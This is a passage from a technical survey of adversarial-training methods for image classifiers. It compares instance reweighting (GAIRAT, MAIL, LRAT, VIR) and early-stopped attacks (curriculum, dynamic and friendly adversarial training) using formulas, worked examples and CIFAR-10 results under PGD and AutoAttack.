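Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example. ResNet-18 can easily fit all the clean training images of CIFAR-10, but on attacked training images neither it nor larger networks got close to zero error within 100 epochs, and adding parameters helped only modestly. Like Mądry and colleagues, who studied small networks, they explain this by saying that fitting the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each image takes far more capacity than fitting the image alone. If capacity is scarce, it should go to the images near the decision boundary, since these determine where the boundary lies.

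A second argument concerns robust overfitting. As standard adversarial training proceeds, PGD fails on more and more of the training images. These easy images come to dominate the average, and the few on which PGD still succeeds have little influence on the update. Easy images have small losses, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not reliably offset their number. They reason that a network trained against the worst perturbations learns to avoid large losses in general, so the size of the loss becomes a poor guide to which images matter.

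The two arguments do not fit together well. In robust overfitting, a network fits its training images too closely, which is odd if it is short of capacity. GAIRAT also raised the error on attacked training images while lowering it on attacked test images. That looks more like regularisation than a better use of limited capacity.

### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT runs PGD for K = 10 steps from the clean image and counts the steps κ that it takes to fool the network. The weight is

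$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

A smaller λ lowers the weights of images with high counts, and an infinite λ gives every image the same weight. For an image that the network misclassifies without an attack, κ is 0. For λ = 0, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used in their main experiment, and λ = −1, which they used with TRADES, the weights are:

| Steps needed, κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
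|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, λ = 0 | 0.99995 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |
| Weight, λ = −1 | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each batch. Suppose a batch of ten has one image at κ = 0, one at κ = 3 and eight at κ = 10. With λ = 0, the rescaled weights are 5.04 for the first image, 4.95 for the second and 0.0002 for each of the other eight, so those eight have almost no effect on training.

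The count is a crude measure of distance. Each step moves a pixel value by at most 0.007, and ε is 0.031, so a value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit on the fifth step. Counts above five therefore reflect how long the attack searches inside the ball more than how far it has to travel. A count of ten can mean either that PGD fooled the model on its last step or that it never did.

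Early in training the counts mean little, so GAIRAT starts with a burn-in period in which every weight is 1. For the wide network discussed below, the burn-in lasted 60 of the 120 epochs.

### Gains under PGD

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested wide networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20 and with PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starts:

| | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best checkpoint | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
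| GAIRAT, best checkpoint | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Standard, last checkpoint | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT, last checkpoint | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |

GAIRAT gains four to seven points of robust accuracy and loses about one point of clean accuracy. The table gives weaker evidence that it relieves robust overfitting. Between the best and last checkpoints, GAIRAT loses 4.1 points under PGD-20 while standard training loses 5.2, but under PGD+ the losses are nearly the same, at 5.3 points for GAIRAT and 5.2 for standard training.

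A version for TRADES that puts the weights on the clean loss beat ordinary TRADES by 6.9 points under PGD-20 but only 2.4 under PGD+, which is a reason for caution. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report in an appendix that the C&W attack lowered the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard training to around 40%. They blamed a mismatch between the training and test attacks.

GAIRAT has one good reported AutoAttack result. With 500,000 extra images, a variant of it reached 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the standard method on the same data. But this variant trains on two attacked copies of each image, giving weight w to the one from PGD and 1 − w to the one from C&W. The two weights add up to 1 for every image, so no image counts for more than another. The result is therefore not evidence for giving more weight to images near the boundary.

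### What stronger attacks found

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and changed one thing about the attack. While PGD computes its gradient, they multiply the network's output scores by a constant, which changes the gradient of cross-entropy but no decision. With a constant of 10, they found:

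| | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scaled | PGD+ | PGD+, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The unscaled figures are the last-checkpoint results from the original GAIRAT paper. Scaling makes the attack weaker against standard training and much stronger against GAIRAT. Under the attack that lowers each model's accuracy most, GAIRAT has 43.27% robust accuracy and standard training has 46.08%, so GAIRAT's apparent gain becomes a loss of almost three points.

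Hitaj and colleagues conclude that the weights cause a subtle form of gradient masking. Running PGD for longer does not reveal it, because the extra steps follow the same poor gradient. A small example suggests how scaling the scores could help the attack. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0 and two wrong classes have 0.9 and 0.2. The wrong classes then have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.19. Following the gradient of cross-entropy raises each wrong class's score in proportion to its probability, so part of each attack step goes toward a class with little chance of overtaking the correct one. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the two probabilities to 0.27 and 0.0002, so almost all of the step goes toward the runner-up. C&W also concentrates on the runner-up, and GAIRAT does badly against it too.

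Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but three other groups did while testing their own methods on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, all three measured GAIRAT's accuracy at between 32.6% and 33.4%, 12 to 16 points below standard adversarial training in the same papers. With wide networks, two of the groups measured 40.3% and 42.3%, or 8 and 10 points below standard adversarial training. A third result, 44.63%, is less than two points below, but it is identical to the C&W figure in the same table and may be a copying error.

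Square Attack gives further evidence of gradient masking, because it does not use gradients yet fooled GAIRAT on more images than PGD did. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, measured a wide GAIRAT network's accuracy as 51.97% under Square Attack and 57.09% under PGD-100. With standard adversarial training, PGD-100 was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 54.45%, compared with 60.12% under Square Attack.

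### Neglected images

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) offers a different explanation. In a GAIRAT model, about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2, so training largely neglected them. This neglect is harmful because those images are safe only against PGD, not against every attack. When Gao and colleagues ranked the training images by vulnerability, the 10,000 most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W.

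Gao and colleagues also trained GAIRAT with C&W in place of PGD, and its accuracy under C&W still dropped. This suggests that the mismatch between training and test attacks is not the only problem. They take this as a sign that the step count works only for PGD.

Their own method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), trains on a PGD copy and a C&W copy of each image. Each copy's weight depends on the network's probabilities for that copy, and a minimum total weight keeps any image from dropping out. For the PGD copy, the weight is

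$$w = 2\sqrt{1 - p_y(x')}$$

where p_y(x′) is the probability of the correct class under attack. Gao and colleagues describe this as weighting within each image and not between images. But the total still varies, because a copy with a probability of 0.1 gets three times the weight of one with 0.9. In effect, LRAT is a mild version of the weighting that it was meant to replace. On ResNet-18 it gained 1.9 points over standard training under PGD and 0.8 under C&W. Under AutoAttack the two were level, at 48.60% and 48.57%.

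### Replacing the step count with a probability gap

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that the step count takes too few values to separate images that differ in vulnerability, and that it depends on the path the attack takes. In one of their examples, PGD stalled at about step 14 and had not fooled the network after 50 steps, so GAIRAT would have treated the image as very safe. PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network on the same image at about step 15.

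Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), measures vulnerability by what they call the probabilistic margin:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')$$

This is the gap in probabilities that Fakorede, Atsague and Tian later used to set ε, except that MAIL computes it on the attacked image. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - b)}}$$

where b is the gap at which the weight is one half, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around b. As in GAIRAT, the method rescales the weights to an average of 1 and uses a burn-in period.

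MAIL has two main versions. MAIL-AT weights the cross-entropy of standard adversarial training, with γ = 10 and b = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES weights only the penalty in TRADES, with γ = 2 and b = 0, so every image keeps its full clean loss. Here are their weights, before rescaling, for the two invented images from the comparison of MART and ARoW and for a third that resists the attack:

| | Resistant image | Confident image | Misclassified image |
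|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 |
| Probabilities under attack | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 |
| Probabilistic margin | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| MAIL-AT weight | 0.00005 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| MAIL-TRADES weight | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

MAIL-AT weights images as unevenly as GAIRAT does, and it gives the high weights to images that the attack pushes far into a wrong class rather than to those near the boundary. An attacked image exactly on the boundary has a gap of zero and a weight of only 0.007. Mislabelled images are likely to be among the highly weighted images, and Wang and colleagues warn that their method may fit such errors. MAIL-TRADES weights images much more evenly, with its largest possible weight about seven times its smallest.

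On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaged over five runs, Wang and colleagues found:

| | Clean | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

MAIL-AT avoids most of GAIRAT's collapse under AutoAttack. It beats equal weighting by more than six points under PGD, but is slightly worse under AutoAttack. The equal-weight baseline is also low. For standard adversarial training of the same architecture, Gao and colleagues measured 48.57% under AutoAttack and Fakorede and colleagues 47.92%, about four points more than MAIL-AT. MAIL-TRADES does improve on TRADES under AutoAttack, by 2.5 points, but loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy.

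An ablation of MAIL-TRADES suggests that the continuous measure matters less than Wang and colleagues claim. When they replaced the smooth weight with a step function taking only the values 0.2 and 0.8, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.60% to 50.30%. With a hinge function that gave some images no weight, it fell to 43.40%. Keeping every image in training therefore seems more important than ranking the images precisely.

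### Combining clean confidence with the effect of the attack

Fakorede and colleagues also suspect that GAIRAT and MAIL do badly under strong attacks because they give easy images too little influence. They designed their own rule, vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), to favour images that are hard to classify even without an attack and images whose predictions the attack changes most. It multiplies two measures of vulnerability and adds a minimum b:

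$$w = a\, e^{-\gamma\, p_y(x)} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + b$$

The exponential is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the clean image. The KL divergence is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. VIR treats the resulting weight as a constant, so training does not directly minimize it.

VIR-AT weights the loss of standard adversarial training, with a = 7, γ = 10 and b = 0.007. The three images above get weights of 0.0071, 0.0077 and 0.174. The attack overturns the prediction for the confident image, but that image gets only slightly more weight than the resistant one because γ = 10 makes the exponential tiny for any image with a high clean probability. The misclassified image gets about 24 times the weight of the resistant one, a far smaller ratio than in GAIRAT. The published algorithm does not rescale these weights to an average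 of 1. If most weights are this small, VIR also shrinks the total loss, which acts much like a lower learning rate late in training.

The two measures have very different effects when used alone. On ResNet-18, weighting by clean confidence alone raised PGD-100 accuracy from 51.58% to 54.50% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 47.92% to 45.48%. GAIRAT fails in the same way, but by a larger margin. Weighting by the KL divergence alone changed neither figure by more than half a point. The full rule reached 56.42% under PGD-100 and 48.21% under AutoAttack.

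### Do unequal weights beat equal ones?

The table below shows how many percentage points each method adds to or subtracts from CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, compared with equal weights in the same paper. The GAIRAT figures come from Wang and colleagues. The PGD attack has 100 steps, except for LRAT, where it has 20.

| | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide, PGD | Wide, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
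| GAIRAT | +5.90 | −11.55 | +9.31 | −8.16 |
| MAIL-AT | +6.34 | −0.68 | +9.43 | −1.36 |
| LRAT | +1.85 | +0.03 | +1.88 | −0.08 |
| VIR-AT | +4.84 | +0.29 | +5.37 | +0.04 |
| LRAT with TRADES | +1.95 | +0.09 | +2.57 | +0.03 |
| MAIL-TRADES | +1.02 | +2.50 | +2.52 | +0.50 |
| VIR-TRADES | +2.79 | +2.71 | +2.75 | +1.46 |

None of the first four methods, which weight the loss of standard adversarial training, clearly beats equal weights under AutoAttack. The largest gain, 0.29 points for VIR-AT, is smaller than the standard deviation of its baseline over four runs. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, VIR-AT is within 0.03 points of standard adversarial training. The gains of five points or more under PGD almost disappear under AutoAttack.

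MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES gain 0.5 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack. On SVHN they gain more, 3.4 and 4.4 points, but their clean accuracy falls by 4.0 and 2.9 points. On CIFAR-100, MAIL-TRADES is 0.1 points behind TRADES and VIR-TRADES is 1.4 points ahead.

The weights in VIR-TRADES also make the penalty stronger for every image. The minimum weight is 1.6, and the method multiplies the penalty by a further 5, so every image gets a penalty weight of at least 8, compared with the TRADES baseline's β = 4 on ResNet-18 and β = 6 on the wide network. On ResNet-18, VIR-TRADES gains robustness and loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy, as one would expect from a larger β. The wide network's result is harder to explain by a larger β, because clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points while AutoAttack accuracy rises by 1.46.

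MAIL-TRADES rescales its weights, so the average weight on the penalty does not increase. However, it loses two points of clean accuracy on both networks, and a TRADES model with a different β might gain as much robustness for the same loss. On ResNet-18, MAIL-TRADES is only one point more robust than the TRADES model that Yang, Kong and Kim trained in a different setup, and it is 0.6 points less accurate on clean images. Much of its 2.5-point gain in robustness may therefore come from comparison with a weaker baseline.

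Neither of these comparisons with TRADES varies β. Plotting a curve for TRADES at many values of β, measured with AutoAttack, would show how much of the gain comes from treating images differently from one another. Balaji and colleagues drew a similar curve for fixed values of ε, but without AutoAttack.

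## Stopping the attack early

GAIRAT runs all ten steps of PGD on every image and uses the number of steps needed to fool the network to weight the loss. Friendly adversarial training instead ends the attack at or soon after the step that fools the network, and weights all the resulting examples equally. An image that the network misclassifies after two steps gets a short attack, while one that it keeps classifying correctly gets all ten steps. The method follows earlier attempts to start training with weak attacks and strengthen them over time.

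### Schedules that make attacks harder for every example

Curriculum learning trains a network on easy tasks before hard ones. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to the number of attack steps. The network trains on clean images in lesson 0 and on one-step PGD examples in lesson 1, and on CIFAR-10 the last lesson uses seven steps. An attack with k steps has a step size of ε/k, so an attack of any length can change a pixel value by up to ε, but longer attacks can correct their direction more often.

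After each epoch, the algorithm measures the share of held-out images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack of the current length or shorter. If this share has not risen for ten epochs, the algorithm restores the best weights and adds one step to the attack for all images at once.

On CIFAR-10, the curriculum alone made networks less robust than standard adversarial training did. Cai and colleagues attacked a DenseNet-161, a deep image network, with PGD of up to 100 steps, C&W and adversarial examples made for other models, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. Standard adversarial training reached 46.18% and the curriculum 41.40%. One problem was that networks forgot how to resist earlier attacks. In a run on SVHN, accuracy under six-step PGD fell from almost 100% after lesson 7 to below 10% after lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed attacks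 of every length used so far in each batch. The DenseNet then withstood all attacks of up to seven steps on 73.05% of CIFAR-10 images, but it withstood the full set of attacks on only 1.20%.

The complete method reached 69.27% because it also rounded every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification. These levels are about 16 units apart on the scale from 0 to 255, so an attack with ε = 8/255 can usually only switch a value between two neighbouring levels. This restricts the attacker, but rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can cause gradient masking. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work easily broke rounding when it was the only defence, and it added less than a point to standard adversarial training. The 68-point gain from rounding therefore needs an independent test with attacks designed for rounding.

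### A convergence criterion for the attack

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, objected that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of an attack's strength, because extra steps can overshoot. Their method, dynamic adversarial training, measures how much the attack could still gain. At the perturbed image xᵏ, their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

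$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle x - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle = \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x^0,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the original image, the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the products, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If the gradient were the same throughout the ball, c would be the largest further increase in loss available to the attack. Take three invented pixel values with ε = 8, in units of 1/255:

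| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (loss per unit) | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.005 |
| Change so far | +8 | −3 | −8 |
| Best change by this gradient | +8 | −8 | +8 |
| Loss still to gain | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The criterion is the sum of the last row, which is 0.13. It reaches zero when every pixel value is at the limit its gradient points towards, or when the gradient is zero. An attack stuck on a flat part of the loss therefore counts as converged, even if it has not fooled the network.

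PGD stops on an image when c falls to a threshold that all images share:

$$c_t = \max\!\big(c_{\max} - t\, c_{\max}/T',\; 0\big)$$

where t is the epoch. On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, so the threshold falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero at epoch 100, out of 120 epochs. The attack in the table would stop at any epoch up to 74 and continue after that. Images can differ in how many steps they need, but at any given epoch they all have to meet the same standard.

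Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that training approaches a point where the gradient of the min-max objective is zero, up to an error proportional to the value of c that the attacks reach. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in each ball, and so has a single peak there, although they describe the inner problem as typically non-concave.

Evidence for weak early attacks comes from an experiment in which replacing PGD with a single step of size ε for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust. On an eight-layer network, dynamic adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.02% to 42.40%, compared with standard adversarial training.

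A shorter and simpler schedule showed no such benefit. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) raised ε gradually from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. ResNet-18 reached between 48.17% and 48.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% without the gradual increase. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' result at the same ε.

### The least harmful input that still fools the network

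Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, introduced friendly adversarial training to solve what they call the cross-over mixture problem. PGD often fools the network after a few steps, but the standard attack continues and can push the image deep into another class's region. The network then has to give the altered image a different label from the clean images around it.

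They illustrate the problem with a small network trained to distinguish birds from deer in CIFAR-10. After a warm-up on clean images, they plotted the outputs of an intermediate layer in two dimensions. The two classes were separate for clean images but heavily mixed for images altered by 20-step PGD. As expected, they mixed much less when each attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, since an attack that stops near the decision boundary has less chance to move the outputs far into the other class. The warm-up also makes the problem look severe, because a network trained only on clean images has almost no resistance to PGD.

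As with IAAT, the overlap is relative to the current network. Yang and colleagues found no overlap between the balls around training images of different classes, so a better boundary could in principle separate the altered images. Friendly adversarial training aims to reach such a boundary in smaller steps.

For an image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the method looks for

$$\tilde{x}_i = \arg\min_{\|\tilde{x} - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) - \min_k L(f(\tilde{x}), k) \ge \rho$$

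The constraint requires the loss for the correct label to exceed the loss for the predicted label by at least ρ, so the network must be wrong with some confidence. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the lowest loss. With cross-entropy, the gap equals the logarithm of the predicted class's probability divided by the correct class's. Suppose an image's ball contains three points, and ρ = 0.1:

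| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.87 | 3.00 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.17 | 2.89 |

Standard adversarial training would use point 3, which has the highest loss. Friendly adversarial training would use point 2, because the network classifies point 1 correctly and point 3 has a higher loss than necessary. If the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, both methods use the one with the highest loss.

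MMA training also uses inputs near the decision boundary, but it searches for the shortest perturbation and can search well beyond 8/255. Friendly adversarial training searches for the lowest loss within a fixed perturbation limit.

### The PGD-K-τ algorithm

Solving this problem exactly would be as hard as the usual inner maximisation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues approximate it with PGD-K-τ, which takes at most K steps and checks the network's prediction before each one. If the prediction is correct, the attack takes the step. It also takes the step the first τ times the prediction is wrong, then stops at the next wrong prediction. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD.

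The table shows one image that the network first misclassifies at step 3 of PGD and another that it misclassifies before any attack. In both cases, the network is assumed to keep misclassifying the image after its first error.

| Prediction checked | Fooled at step 3, τ = 0 | Fooled at step 3, τ = 1 | Already misclassified, τ = 0 | Already misclassified, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | correct, take step 1 | correct, take step 1 | wrong, stop | wrong, set τ to 0, take step 1 |
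| After step 1 | correct, take step 2 | correct, take step 2 | | wrong, stop |
| After step 2 | correct, take step 3 | correct, take step 3 | | |
| After step 3 | wrong, stop | wrong, set τ to 0, take step 4 | | |
| After step 4 | | wrong, stop | | |
| Total steps | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With τ = 0, the network trains on the unaltered version of any image it already misclassifies. Each step in the main experiments moves a pixel value by at most 0.007, so three steps can change it by up to 5.4/255 and four by up to 7.1/255. Early stopping thus gives each image its own effective perturbation size, without the stored values and extra attacks that IAAT needs.

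Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ. But τ times the step size is a distance in pixel values, while ρ is a difference in loss, so the same τ can correspond to very different values of ρ on different images.

They tried every τ from 0 to 10 on ResNet-18 and a small network. As τ increased, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose until about τ = 2 and then levelled off, so they recommend choosing τ from 0 to 3. Moving from τ = 0 to τ = 1 gives misclassified images one small attack step instead of none. That step may matter a good deal, because Zou and colleagues found that even a weak attack on these images worked almost as well as PGD.

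Stopping early also saves gradient computations. Ten-step PGD computes ten gradients for every image, whereas the first image in the table needs three or four. In the measured runs, the average number of gradients per image was lower for smaller τ. It rose during training as the network became harder to fool, with a small jump at each cut in the learning rate. Running time falls by less if the hardware must process the whole batch until the last attack finishes.

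Zhang, Xu and colleagues regard their method as a curriculum that adjusts itself, because attacks get longer as the network improves. They criticize curriculum and dynamic adversarial training for needing hand-tuned schedules, but their main experiments also use one. For the wide network in the first comparison below, τ starts at 0 and rises by 1 at epoch 50 and again at epoch 90.

Others had the same idea independently. According to Pang and colleagues, the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition stopped PGD early during training. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) proposed adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), which Zhang, Xu and colleagues see as support for their formulation. Sitawarin and colleagues put more emphasis on gradually increasing difficulty, which they call progressive hardening. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off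 in Adversarial Training* (2024) describes Sitawarin and colleagues' 2021 method as a curriculum that smooths the loss.

### What a tighter bound proves

Zhang, Xu and colleagues justify their objective with an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is the probability that some perturbation within ε makes the network wrong:

$$R_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^*(f(X'), Y)\big]$$

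If some perturbation in the ball makes the network misclassify the image, L\* is the lowest loss among the misclassified points, plus ρ. Otherwise, L\* is the highest loss in the ball. The bound holds for any nonnegative loss that is at least 1 whenever the network is wrong. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms meets this condition, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half when it misclassifies an input.

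In base 2, the losses at points 2 and 3 above are 1.25 and 4.32. The image adds one error to the adversarial risk at either point, which supports the claim that pushing an image further past the boundary doesn't add errors. The image adds 4.32 to a bound based on the highest loss. It adds 1.25 plus ρ to the friendly bound, which is closer to the true value of 1.

Training on point 2 does not necessarily produce a more robust network. Both bounds apply to a given classifier, and the classifier that minimises the tighter bound can still have a higher adversarial risk than the one that minimises the looser bound. An update that corrects point 2 may leave point 3 misclassified, so the image remains vulnerable. The theorem also assumes the point with the lowest loss among all misclassified points in the ball, while PGD-K-τ returns a point on a single path.

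The bound is also looser than it needs to be. Its second term already includes every image that the network misclassifies under some perturbation, including those it misclassifies without an attack. The clean loss in the first term therefore only makes the bound larger, and the basic version of friendly adversarial training does not use the clean loss.

### Higher clean accuracy, or a larger training ε

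Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 and compared it with published figures. All attacks in the table use a perturbation size of about 8/255, whatever the ε in training:

| | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| Friendly, training ε = 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
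| Friendly, training ε = 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

At 8/255, friendly adversarial training raises clean accuracy by two points, to 89.34%, and matches the standard baseline under attack. At 16/255, it gains four points under PGD-20 and almost two under C&W, with nearly the same clean accuracy as the baseline. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a network can be made robust without losing clean accuracy, but 89.34% is still about six points below what Mądry and colleagues' network reached without adversarial training.

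The table has no standard network trained at 16/255, but a separate experiment on ResNet-18 suggests that early stopping makes larger perturbation sizes usable. When the training ε rose above about 0.06, or 15/255, standard adversarial training largely failed. Friendly adversarial training continued to work against PGD attacks, but above 0.075 both methods did badly against C&W attacks.

The baseline figures of 87.30% and 45.80% also date from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiment. Wang, Ma and colleagues reused them, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues copied them without retraining the network. Fakorede and colleagues' similar standard network later scored more than six points higher under PGD-20 than the table's best result for friendly adversarial training. Part of that gap may come from robust overfitting, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues report results from the last epoch instead of the best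 checkpoint.

Early stopping also works with other losses. In the TRADES version, the attack increases the KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions but still stops when the predicted label is wrong. The MART version likewise keeps MART's loss and stops the attack early. With WideResNet-34-10, the results were:

| | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
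| Friendly TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| Friendly TRADES, ε = 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |
| MART | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| Friendly MART, ε = 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
| Friendly MART, ε = 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the friendly version of TRADES loses 0.6 points of accuracy under PGD-20 and gains 1.7 points on clean images. At 16/255, it gains half a point under PGD-20 and loses half a point on clean images. With β = 1, early stopping slightly improves on TRADES in both measures, from 88.64% to 89.94% on clean images and from 49.14% to 49.70% under PGD-20.

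None of the four friendly models in the table improves on its original under C&W. Friendly MART at 16/255 gains 0.9 points under PGD-20 but loses 0.8 under C&W. This is the same pattern that revealed GAIRAT's weakness, though the differences here are smaller.

### AutoAttack results

Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not report AutoAttack scores, but Pang and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 with a well-tuned standard baseline. They raised τ by one at each of two epochs, chosen in three different ways:

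| | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

With the shorter attacks, clean accuracy rises by three to four points. Accuracy falls by less than one point under PGD-10 but by about two to two and a half points under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 misses most of the loss in robustness. The shorter attacks may leave parts of the perturbation ball where the network has had little training, and a more varied attack is more likely to find errors there. Pang and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-10, as Yang, Kong and Kim did when they tested ARoW.

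Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, chose friendly adversarial training for its balance of clean and robust accuracy. They used it to train a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They attacked both with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network had 81.89% clean and 52.00% robust accuracy, while the transformer had 92.36% clean and only 25.00% robust accuracy. Without a transformer trained by the standard method for comparison, we can't tell how much of this weakness comes from early stopping.

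Researchers still use friendly adversarial training as a baseline. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) retrained models with it, with standard adversarial training, and with a simple method that averages the loss on clean and attacked images. The last method is a useful control because it also raises clean accuracy but does not adapt the attack to each image.

| | Clean, standard | Clean, averaged loss | Clean, friendly | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, averaged loss | AutoAttack, friendly |
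|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 | 87.34 | 87.72 | 44.37 | 40.06 | 43.14 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32 | 89.27 | 89.65 | 46.11 | 44.81 | 44.73 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 | 60.87 | 61.71 | 23.87 | 19.17 | 20.01 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74 | 63.75 | 65.30 | 25.64 | 22.98 | 21.38 |

Friendly adversarial training again has higher clean accuracy and lower AutoAttack accuracy than the standard method in every row. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy is about four points lower, which is a sixth of the standard network's robust accuracy. For ResNet-18, early stopping has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than averaging the losses, with a three-point advantage under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. For the wide network, the two methods are almost equal on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 early stopping is 1.6 points more accurate on clean images and 1.6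 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

Wang, Mo and colleagues object to making one network balance two conflicting aims. They train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, and periodically combine the two copies' weights. On CIFAR-10, their wide network reached 91.03% accuracy on clean images and 52.91% under AutoAttack. However, they are testing competitors to their own method, and their standard ResNet-18 is four points less robust under AutoAttack than the one Pang and colleagues trained.

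Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with standard adversarial training at smaller uniform values of ε, but neither group did this for early stopping. The comparison would show whether stopping each attack at its own point is better than weakening all attacks equally.

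## Choosing step size and attack strategy for each example

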